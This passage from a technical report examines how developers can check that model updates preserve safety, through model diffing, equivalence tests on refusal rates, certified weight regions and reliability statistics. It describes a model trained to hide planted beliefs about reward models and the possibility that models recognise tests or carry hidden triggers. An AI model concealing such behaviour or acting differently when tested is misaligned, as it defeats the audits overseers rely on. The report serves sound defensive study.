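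1. Take 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text and keep the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. Run both models on the text, and at each position subtract the old model's score for every token from the new model's.
3. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

The text doesn't have to be about the subject of the fine-tuning. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even where it would never write the word. A variant of the last step groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together, which can separate two subjects learned in the same update.

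The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. "Chocolate" came eighth in the list and was among the most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions. "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the beliefs, came fifth.

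Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, so it may have missed up to about 35. Even a third may overstate its success, because the researchers matched tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without that list who sees "chocolate" knows only that something about chocolate has changed. The beliefs that showed up also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought out one about colour words in Spanish answers, and maths problems brought out one about writing probabilities as odds. The method requires access to the logits, which limits its use by outsiders, and works only if both models divide text into the same tokens, which limits its use across model generations.

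*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models using only their written answers. The researchers gave both models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". The researchers assigned each hypothesis to whichever model showed the behaviour more often, and dropped groups in which neither model accounted for at least 65% of the differences. A language model judge then checked the hypotheses against answers to 500 new prompts.

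Kempf and colleagues applied this to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025, and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose about twentyfold, from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The researchers confirmed both figures separately. These changes are probably harmless, but they show that an update can greatly change a model's visible behavior without users being told.

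The researchers also tested two models with known planted changes. One had been trained on risky financial tips and tended to give harmful advice. The researchers found this tendency even though it appeared in only 3.4% of the new comparisons. The other model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Their method missed this, as did a rival method based on internal features of a separate "reader" model. Both instead detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

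The model did make the assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so. When the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of those 57, fewer than 7% contained the assumption, which was not significantly different from the original model's rate. The failure therefore came mostly from the choice of prompts. A developer could fix this by writing prompts that target the behaviour, but only if it already suspects the behaviour exists.

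Both results show that a diffing method can return a plausible list of changes and still leave out the important one. Neither is good evidence of the average miss rate, because one is a single miss in two attempts and the other comes from an unrepresentative sample of 52 beliefs planted in one model. With a real update, nobody knows how many changes the list is missing.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

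Suppose a developer gives the old and new versions of a model 1,000 harmful prompts each to test whether the update has weakened its refusals. The old version refuses 98.0% of them and the new one 97.6%. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual test (p ≈ 0.54). As in the earlier example with 200 prompts, that does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

The developer should instead ask how large a drop the data still allow. The observed drop is 0.4 percentage points, and its standard error, if the two sets of prompts are independent, is:

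√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000 + 0.976 × 0.024 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 points

The 90% confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.7 to 1.5 points. If the developer promised that refusals would not drop by more than one point, these data do not support the promise. A one-point drop is also larger than it sounds, because a fall from 98% to 97% means 50% more harmful answers.

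In an equivalence test, the developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would accept. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop larger than the margin and one to rule out a rise larger than the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin, and fail otherwise. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) applies the method this way to ratings of sound quality. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a stricter 95% interval, which here would run from −0.9 to 1.7 points. If only a drop matters, the developer can leave out the test for a rise, which gives the non-inferiority test that Lee and colleagues use.

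A difference can also be statistically significant but within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points and the margin was 10. A margin that wide may be reasonable for puzzles, but for refusals of harmful requests it would let nearly any update pass. An equivalence result is therefore only as convincing as the reason for its margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one within which the data support equivalence. In the refusal example this is about 1.5 points, and readers can judge whether that is small enough.

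To narrow the interval, the developer can use more prompts. With the same refusal rates, it would need about 3,200 per version to rule out a one-point drop. A cheaper way is to give both versions the same 1,000 prompts and compare the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and pairing removes this shared variation. The old version answered 20 harmful prompts and the new one 24. Suppose 18 of these are the same prompts. Then only the old version answered 2, and only the new one answered 6, so the versions disagree on 8. The standard error is now:

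√(8 − 4² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 points

With the same refusal rates and number of prompts as before, the 90% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9 points, which excludes a one-point drop. By this formula, which is only approximate for such small counts, the developer could still exclude a one-point drop if the versions disagreed on up to 12 prompts, but not if they disagreed on 14.

To pair results, the developer must keep the result for every prompt and record which results belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results of a reasoning experiment but did not link them across conditions, so it could only call its finding of equivalence suggestive.

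A test can also contain fewer independent prompts than it appears to. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests, each worded ten ways, and all ten versions of a request always get the same result, the effective sample size is 100. The unpaired interval would then run from about −3.0 to 3.8 points. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the non-inferiority test for such clustered data.

### What a difference report must contain

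A developer that relies on a small difference should write down enough for someone else to judge it. A usable report has five parts:

1. The measure. The report states how the developer compared the versions, on which inputs and with which settings. "A 2% change" means nothing until the reader knows whether it refers to weights, tokens or test results.
2. The bound. The developer sets the largest acceptable difference before measuring and explains how it follows from the margin in the predecessor's safety case. It then reports the whole confidence interval, because the worst value in that interval is the one that has to fit within the bound.
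3. The coverage. The report lists the topics, languages, tools and types of user that the comparison included, and the known gaps. Even within the covered area, rare behaviour can escape. If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent prompts, its true rate could still be about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 3,000 cases daily.
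4. The detection rate on planted changes. The developer trains known changes into copies of the predecessor, gives the copies to people who don't know what the changes are, and reports how many they find. If they find all of 20, the true detection rate for such changes is probably at least 86%. The planted changes should resemble the dangerous ones and sit among ordinary training data, because a model trained on one narrow subject is unrealistically easy to catch.
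5. Proof that the compared files are the deployed ones. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any alteration to the file changes the code. Felicio took one of her models from an unofficial copy and relied on matching hashes to show that its weight files were identical to the official release. A developer can publish the hashes of both versions in the same way, but must also show that its servers load those files. If it compresses the model before offering it to customers, it should compare the compressed version.

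## Updates that come with a proof that a property is preserved

For some small networks, a developer can use formal verification to prove that an update preserves a property, instead of estimating how much damage the update might do. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a test checks one input, while formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region. The same idea works for weights. If a developer proves that a property holds for every setting of the weights in some region, it can accept any update that stays inside that region, with the bridging premise established by calculation.

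### Safe regions of weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, begin by defining a safe way of updating a model. Let θ stand for the model's weights. A function φ scores how badly the model does on an example, so lower is better, and δ is the worst average score that the developer will accept. An update mechanism M is any procedure that takes the weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. The mechanism is δ-safe if, for every possible D′:

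average of φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y) ≤ δ

The average is over inputs x and correct answers y from the original task. "Every possible D′" includes data an attacker has chosen. It also includes an empty dataset, so the predecessor itself must meet the limit. The definition sets no requirement for the new task, and a mechanism that never changes the model counts as safe.

To allow some learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weight settings that contains the predecessor and in which every point meets the limit. The developer can then train however it likes and move the resulting weights to the nearest point in the region, a step called projection. The guarantee depends only on where the weights end up, so the developer doesn't need to trust the new data or the training method. The researchers have in mind rules like those in the United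 States, where regulators already allow some preplanned changes to medical devices if the manufacturer can show in advance that the changes are safe.

A larger region leaves more room for learning, but finding the largest one is intractable. It could have any shape, in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights, and every point in it would have to meet the limit. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore consider only simple shapes, such as a box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper bound, or a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that can have slanted sides. They also estimate the average score from a finite sample.

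Interval bound propagation checks a box by replacing each weight with its range and calculating the range of every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for an example's right answer is higher than the highest possible score for any wrong answer, every model in the box gets that example right. The check takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. The calculated ranges always contain the true ones, so the check never passes an unsafe box, but it may reject a safe one because the calculated ranges can be too wide.

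The search for a good box alternates between enlarging it and penalising it for exceeding the limit. The search uses a smoother substitute for accuracy, which is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, but the final certificate uses accuracy itself.

### A model with two weights

Imagine a filter that scores requests using two features, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, a and b:

score = a × x₁ + b × x₂

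In the predecessor, both weights are 1. The developer requires a harmful request with features (1, 1) to score at least 1, and two harmless requests with features (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) to score at most 0.8. The weights are therefore safe if

a + b ≥ 1, a ≤ 2 and b ≤ 2

On a graph of a against b, these conditions form a triangle with corners at (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (2, 2) and an area of 4.5. In the largest box that fits inside, each weight ranges from 0.5 to 2, giving an area of 2.25, half that of the triangle. At the box's worst corner, both weights are 0.5 and the harmful request scores exactly 1. The largest zonotope that fits is a hexagon that covers two-thirds of the triangle.

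Suppose a training update would set a = 0.8 and b = −0.3. The harmful request would then score only 0.5, so the update is unsafe. Projection onto the box raises b to 0.5, which raises the score to 1.3. Now suppose the update would set a = 1.6 and b = 0.1. This update is safe, because the harmful request would score 1.7, but it lies outside the box. Projection still raises b to 0.5, so the developer loses part of a safe update.

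The developer keeps the weights (1.6, 0.5) and adds a second task. Another harmful request, with features (1, 0), must score at least 1, and a harmless one, with features (0, 0.8), must score at most 0.8. This requires a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 1. To preserve both tasks, later updates must stay where the two regions overlap, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0.5 and 1. The overlap has an area of 0.5, less than a quarter of the first box's area. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle a series of tasks the same way. Each new task can only reduce the region allowed for later updates, and their algorithm stops if no overlap remains.

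### Digits, photographs and hate speech

In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another. It had two small convolutional layers, with about 1,800 weights in total, and an output layer. In the hardest version, where the network had to distinguish all the digits it had seen so far, the method was competitive with standard ways of preventing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Learning two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the safe region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. InterContiNet, an earlier method that also restricts weights to intervals, took 70 seconds.

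For photographs they used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights. They trained all of it on the first pair of classes, and after that updated and certified only the final layer. When the task was to sort animals from vehicles, the network was more accurate than those trained with rival methods, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those networks reached without a guarantee.

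The experiments with language models also certified only a final layer. Five models from OpenAI and other companies converted text into lists of numbers, and a linear layer classified the text as hateful or not from those numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the layer on one collection of online comments, computed a safe region for it, and updated it on five other collections. The updated classifiers kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the first collection but sometimes performed slightly worse on the new one. A similar experiment on the sentiment of reviews in several languages also gave useful guarantees.

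Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call this the first evidence that such guarantees are possible in real language-model pipelines. The claim is fair but limited, because the language models themselves never changed. The proofs cover a layer of at most several thousand weights that chooses between two or three answers.

### How many examples the guarantee needs

The proof covers every model in the region, but only on the examples in the sample. To extend it to the whole task, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a statistical bound. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer claim the limit δ with confidence 1 − β if the worst average score on N examples is at most

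δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.039. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the developer must therefore show that no model in the region makes errors on more than 6.1% of the sample. With 10,000 examples, this limit rises to 8.8%.

This formula is adequate for ordinary accuracy but impractical for rare catastrophes. Even if a developer saw no failures, it would need about 150 trillion examples to guarantee a failure rate below one in ten million. A formula designed for rare events would still require about 30 million.

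The examples must also be independent draws from the task, and the developer must not have used them to train the model or choose the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a held-out sample, but the pseudocode for their experiments uses the same dataset to train the model and compute the region. A developer that relies on the guarantee should use fresh examples for the final certificate.

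### Proving that two networks agree

Another approach is to compare two finished networks. In differential verification, the developer tries to prove that the old network f and the new network f′ differ by less than a small amount ε for every input x in some region:

|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε

*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) explains why a verifier should analyse the difference between two networks directly. Suppose the old network computes 2.1x and the new one 2x, and x lies between −1 and 1. A verifier that analyses them separately finds output ranges of −2.1 to 2.1 and −2 to 2, which would allow the outputs to be as much as 4.1 apart. The actual difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The ReluDiff tool goes through both networks together and tracks the difference at each pair of corresponding neurons.

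Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 bits to 16, a simple form of quantization. The networks were for avoiding aircraft collisions, recognizing handwritten digits and recognizing human activities. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of two other tools proved more than 413. On one set of 42 aircraft problems, it took less than 50 seconds, while a rival tool took over six hours. On the largest network, which had 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel of an image could vary slightly.

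A proof of this kind is useful for inheritance because the developer doesn't have to specify everything it wants from the network. Any claim about outputs that holds for the predecessor by a margin larger than ε also holds for the successor, provided the inputs lie in the region the proof covers. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that specifying what a network should do is a problem "at most partially solved", whereas stating that two networks should agree is fairly easy.

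However, most updates are meant to change a model's behavior. Even pruning, which removes weights from a network to reduce the computation it needs, changes some answers, so Teuber and colleagues consider it typically impossible to prove that the old and new networks always choose the same answer across a large range of inputs. They propose a weaker property, under which the new network must agree only where the old one was confident, for example at least 90% sure. On networks that classify particle jets at CERN, their tool proved this property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. It was typically over 300 times faster on the cases both could solve, though larger weight changes can reduce this advantage. But the property doesn't cover inputs on which the old network was unsure, and those may matter most for a safety claim.

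Researchers have since applied the same technique to a single network given two similar inputs, as in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). The networks remain small. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

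### Reusing an old proof

A developer can also reuse the predecessor's proof to verify the successor faster. Many verifiers split a hard problem into easier cases, for instance by whether a neuron is active, and keep splitting until they can settle every case. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) save the splits that worked for the old network and start from them when verifying the new one. In a small worked example, this cuts the number of cases to analyse from nine to three. Across the experiments, the average speed-up was 2.4 times for image networks and 3.8 times for aircraft networks, and the largest was 43 times.

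An earlier method saves part of the old network's proof at a middle layer. It records a region of neuron values from which the rest of the network is sure to give an acceptable output, then adjusts that region for the new network. If the new network's values at that layer fall inside the adjusted region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The method requires a bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ at each layer. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, report a median speed-up of 1.55 times for quantized networks and a maximum of 4.1. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that how often such regions can be reused varies widely between settings.

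In both methods, the verifier still proves the property for the new network. If the old proof is a poor guide, the developer loses time but does not accept a false claim. Using the old proof only to speed up re-testing is safer than inheriting its conclusion, but saves less time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, improved on the 2023 method by first checking the cases most likely to contain a failure. On 1,445 problems, the gain came mainly where the updated network violated the property.

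A proof can also carry over when the network stays the same and the new check covers only a subset of the old inputs. If a network has no failures in a large region, it has none in a smaller region inside it. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse earlier results for such subsets and report speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. A wider region requires new work, as Ariane 5's new trajectory did. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers this harder case for self-driving cars, which keep meeting inputs that the original proof did not cover.

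### Why the regions shrink in large models

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and its output must not move by more than 1. Each weight can move by only 0.001, because the bound must hold even if all 1,000 weights move in the same direction at once. The next layer receives these widened ranges and widens them further. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep network the early layers may end up effectively frozen. *InTAct* (2025), another method for learning new tasks, limits its guarantee to the classifier at the end of an image model, because bounds calculated through the whole model would be too loose.

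Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reply that their method applies in principle to a model of any size, because it doesn't depend on how the developer arrived at the original weights. They also suggest ways to make better use of a limited region. They found the largest region was often not the most useful, because the search gave extra room to weights that hardly mattered, so they save several regions and choose whichever suits the update best.

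If the developer already has some data from the next task, it can reserve the room for the weights that task needs. In a test on digits, this raised accuracy on the second task from 20% to 73%, with 82.5% of the weights frozen. Without such data, the best result was 39%, and results varied widely between runs. A developer that has kept old examples can also compute a new region around the updated weights.

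These measures make a small region more useful, but the bounds still loosen with depth. The experiment that improved a language model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers gives some hope, since it suggests that useful training may need very few parameters. But a proof would have to follow the effect of those 13 numbers through every layer.

For now, formal methods work on large models only for narrower questions. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses whether two software implementations of a model perform the same computation. A proof that they do would support inheriting the safety case when a developer moves unchanged weights to new software, but not when the developer changes the weights.

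Developers of large language models rely on training methods that try to preserve safety without proving it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even when weight changes are limited, the model's internal activations can shift and lead to unsafe outputs. A certified region also limits only the weights, but it comes with a proof about the outputs for all weights in the region. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning will degrade alignment even if the first updates appear unrelated to it. Projecting the weights onto a certified region would prevent this, but only if someone could compute the region and express alignment as a score.

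### From a provable property to a safety claim

To certify a region, the developer needs a score for each input, a limit on the average score and a source of representative inputs. The claim "The model refuses at least 98% of requests drawn from this collection" fits this form if the developer can define a refusal. The claim "The model has no dangerous goals" doesn't fit, because no single answer shows whether a model has such goals and the developer can't sample the situations in which it would act on them. A model that behaves well on ordinary inputs and badly after a rare trigger could meet almost any limit on an average.

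Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of score open and list alignment as one property it could measure. For example, they propose letting customers fine-tune a model while its publisher guarantees that the original alignment is preserved. Their experiments, however, measure accuracy on questions with known answers. If a developer scored alignment by the share of good answers on a test set, the proof would show that the update preserves that share. The developer would still need a separate argument that good answers indicate good intentions.

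The proof may not support an inability claim if a user has the weights, because that user can fine-tune the model without applying the projection, which can take it out of the certified region.

The closest match in a safety case is probably a small classifier that flags suspicious requests as part of a control claim, since it could closely resemble the hate-speech classifiers in the experiments. A developer could prove that an update keeps the classifier's average accuracy above a set minimum. But attackers choose requests to get past the classifier, so its average accuracy on a sample of past requests may be a poor guide to its accuracy against them.

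## The predecessor's track record and the build-up of doubt

Nobody can yet prove that an update to a large language model is harmless, so developers rely partly on experience. By the time a successor is ready, people may have used its predecessor millions of times without a disaster, and Anthropic takes such experience into account in its risk reports. How strongly this experience supports the successor's safety depends mainly on how likely the update is to have broken something.

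IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. By this strict rule, the predecessor's record is worth nothing once the model is updated. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this is too severe. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence, though it is hard to work out how relevant.

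### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much evidence an old system's record provides about the reliability of its replacement in the same job, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They measure reliability by the probability that the system fails when needed. Since nobody knows this probability exactly, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a degree of belief to each possible value, and updates it as test results come in.

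A full prior for two systems would have to cover every combination of old and new failure probabilities, and few assessors could justify them all. Littlewood and colleagues ask for only two beliefs: how good the old system is likely to be, and the probability c that the new one is no worse, which leaves a probability of 1 − c that it is worse. Many priors fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result for the new system.

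Before any testing, the results are harsh. If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and c is 90%, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.10

This is a hundred times worse than the old system. The assessor has allowed a 10% chance that the new system is worse without limiting how much worse, so the method assumes that a worse system would always fail. A few clean tests rule that out. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, ten clean tests of the new system bring the worst-case probability of failure down to 0.005, and 1,000 bring it down to 0.00104.

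After that, more tests hardly help, and the worst case never falls below 0.001. A system that is "no worse" than the old one may be only as good, and the assessor has not claimed that the old one is any better than one failure in 1,000. To get below 0.001, the assessor needs grounds for a stronger belief about the old system. If there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests of the new one reduce the worst case to 0.000037.

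An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might take a shortcut and use their beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this becomes too optimistic once testing begins. In one of their examples, the old system has an expected failure probability of about one in 1,000, and the new system passes 100,000 tests. The shortcut then gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the worst case that fits the evidence is 26 in a million. The shortcut gives too little weight to the possibility that the old system was poor and the new one is only just good enough to pass the tests.

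The method's main weakness is the number c. Littlewood and colleagues chose their values for illustration and knew of no real case in which anyone had estimated it. A developer could estimate it from its own past updates, but supporting a 1% chance of breakage from history alone would take about 300 comparable updates, all checked and found harmless.

The same mathematics applies when unchanged software moves to a setting that people believe is no more demanding than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues give Ariane 5 as an example where this belief was wrong.

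### A million uses and one update

Suppose people have used the old version of a model a million times without a certain harmful event. If the uses are independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the event happens at most about 3 times in a million uses, and it cautiously takes this as the old rate. It also thinks there is a 1% chance that the update broke whatever prevented the event, in which case the new version would cause it once in 1,000 uses. The expected rate for the new version, per million uses, is

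0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 13

About 10 of the 13 come from doubt about the update, so a longer record for the old version barely reduces the total. With ten million clean uses instead of one million, the old version's rate falls to 0.3 in a million, but the expected rate for the new version is still about 10.3.

Testing the new version helps much more. A broken model would get through 3,000 trials without the event only about 5% of the time, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is 0.05. An intact model would get through about 99% of the time. If all 3,000 trials are clean, the chance that the update broke the model falls from 1% to

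(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05%

and the expected rate falls to 3.5 in a million. This calculation assumes that the fault would show up in the trials as often as in real use, and that it is common enough for 3,000 trials to catch. The table shows what happens if either assumption is wrong.

| If the update broke the model, the event would occur | Chance that the model is broken after 3,000 clean trials | Expected rate per million uses |
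|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 uses, in tests as in real use | 0.05% | 3.5 |
| Once in 100,000 uses, in tests as in real use | 0.98% | 3.1 |
| Once in 1,000 real uses, with a 10% chance that it never appears in tests | 0.15% | 4.5 |
| Once in 1,000 real uses, but never in tests | 1% | 13 |

With the rarer fault, the trials leave the doubt almost unchanged, and the developer would need 300,000 of them to get the same reduction. The expected rate stays low only because the fault would seldom cause the event. After 3,000 clean trials, the fault that adds most to the expected rate is one that occurs about once in 3,000 uses, because it is rare enough to have a fair chance of not appearing in the trials and common enough to matter afterwards. Even this fault raises the expected rate only to about 4.2 in a million, so if the trials resemble real use, the developer doesn't need to know how common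 the fault would be.

Faults that never appear in tests are a bigger problem. A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or the fault may need a trigger that no tester tried. In that case, a million clean trials are no better evidence of safety than 3,000. Even a 10% chance that the fault would be hidden leaves at least a 0.1% chance that the model is broken, however long testing continues.

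The old version's record has a similar weakness, because it includes only events that somebody noticed. If monitoring catches one harmful event in ten, a million uses with no detected harm show only that the rate is below about 30 in a million. Perfect monitoring would lower that bound to about 3 in a million, but the acceptable rate for a catastrophe may be far lower still, so a clean record of this length can support the safety case but isn't enough on its own.

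### Why the developer expects no harm

Two developers who are both 99% confident that a new version is no worse than the old one can be entitled to different conclusions, depending on what their confidence is based on. Suppose engineers build a new system from scratch with better methods, and experience shows that 99% of such systems are no worse than those built the old way. That figure describes systems in general, and the other 1% could consist entirely of cases in which the old system was exceptionally good. A very long clean record for the old system is evidence that it was exceptionally good, so the record can reduce confidence in the new one. In one example in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022), this happens after about 500 million clean uses.

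The paradox disappears if the developer has the same confidence in the update whatever the old system's true failure rate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this belief unconditional improvement. It is reasonable if, for example, engineers have added an independent safety monitor to an existing system and changed nothing else. The researchers prove that as the old system's clean record grows, the confidence it can guarantee in the new system approaches a ceiling. Until someone tests the new system, the ceiling equals the confidence that the change did no harm. If that confidence is 99%, and the new system must fail less than once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 clean trials of the new system raise the ceiling to 99.95%, in line with the calculation above.

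A patch that only adds a safeguard to an AI model might qualify as an unconditional improvement, while a newly pretrained model is more like a system built from scratch. Most updates are meant to make the model more useful. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change made to improve a self-driving car's performance does not imply that the car is safer, and they leave such changes to future work. For such an AI update, a developer needs another reason to believe that the chance of breakage is low, such as knowing what the training data contained.

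### Twenty small updates

If each of 20 updates has an independent 1% chance of breaking the property, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With the figures from the example and no new tests, the expected rate would rise from 3 to about 185 in a million. At Composer's full speed of more than 1,700 versions a year, each update's chance of breaking the property would have to be below about 6 in a million to keep the total chance of breakage below 1% a year without testing.

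Regular testing greatly reduces this build-up. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 fresh trials on every version and all of them are clean. A fault from the third update would have had to escape the trials on that version and on the 17 versions that followed. The chance that such a fault is still there after 20 updates therefore stays close to 0.05%. However, faults that never appear in tests still accumulate. If one fault in ten is hidden in this way, each update adds a 0.1% chance of a hidden fault, which adds up to 2% over 20 updates. After a long series of well-tested updates, nearly all the remaining doubt is about faults that the tests can't detect.

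Small changes can also add up without any single update breaking the model. Version C may differ materially from version A even if B does not differ materially from A and C does not differ materially from B. If a risk score starts at 0.30, as in the earlier example, and each update adds 0.02, the tenth update brings it to the limit of 0.50.

How often this happens in real AI models is unclear. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) survey systems that take part in their own improvement. They describe it as an open question whether a model's protections survive long sequences of different updates. They recommend scoring all versions with the same fixed evaluator, and they warn that a fault discovered in a late version may date from a much earlier one. A developer that keeps its old versions can check them to find where the fault began.

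### Fixed and rolling reference versions

A developer can compare each update with the version just before it (a rolling reference) or with the last version it assessed in full (a fixed reference). A rolling reference carries a risk that medical researchers know from drug trials as bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the last one, the approved drugs can get gradually worse.

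Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update had to be better on one measure and could be up to 5 percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures alternating. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version kept approving them, and the final version was much worse than the first on both measures.

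Comparing updates only with the first version caused a different problem. In another simulation, the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. By then it was so much better than the first version that later versions could lose much of that gain and still pass, and the policy performed about as badly as approving every update. Feng and colleagues controlled both problems by requiring each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far.

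The fixed reference is the more natural choice for inheriting a safety claim, because the developer established the claim and measured the margin for that version. A successor can lose some of the safety gains made since then and still be as safe as the claim requires. But the developer may have come to rely on those gains, for instance by removing a safeguard because the model had become better at refusing. In that case, the developer should also compare new versions with the improved one.

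Feng and colleagues' main policies also assume that patients stay much the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling errors in a series of approvals depend on this assumption. The assumption does not hold for chatbots, so a developer has to keep updating its test prompts and run the reference version on the new prompts too.

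*SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for training a language model on one subject after another, uses the original model as a fixed reference. After each round of training, it measures what share of 200 harmful prompts the model refuses. If this refusal rate has fallen too far below the original model's, the method trains the model on safety examples to restore it. This repair was triggered three times in 15 rounds. With only 200 prompts, a refusal rate near 90% is uncertain by about 4 percentage points in either direction, so the method could miss a moderate decline. The repair also changes the model's weights, so it could introduce new problems.

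A reference version eventually needs replacing, either because the product has changed so much that comparisons with the old version mean little or because the developer can no longer run it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a "bridge test" for replacing it. The new reference may score at most a stated amount below the old one, on the same measure and the same kind of tasks. The total decline from the original version is then at most the sum of the allowances from all the bridge tests plus the allowance for the latest update.

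Suppose an update may score up to 2 points below the current reference, and the developer has replaced the reference five times, each time allowing the new one to score up to 1 point below the old one. The latest version can be at most 7 points below the original. With a rolling reference, where each update is compared with the one before it, the same 2-point allowance could lower the score by 40 points over 20 updates.

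This guarantee is statistical, and maintaining it takes more test examples as the series gets longer. The developer sets one overall chance of error, say 5%, and divides it among all the tests it will ever run, with a smaller share for each later test. If it tracks two measures, the twentieth test needs about 2.2 times as many examples as the first for the same precision. Lonkar also simulated an automatic grader that scored new versions too highly. At least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series when the grader wasn't checked against a more trusted one, and none passed when it was. He has not tested the scheme on a real AI agent.

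### When a full reassessment is due

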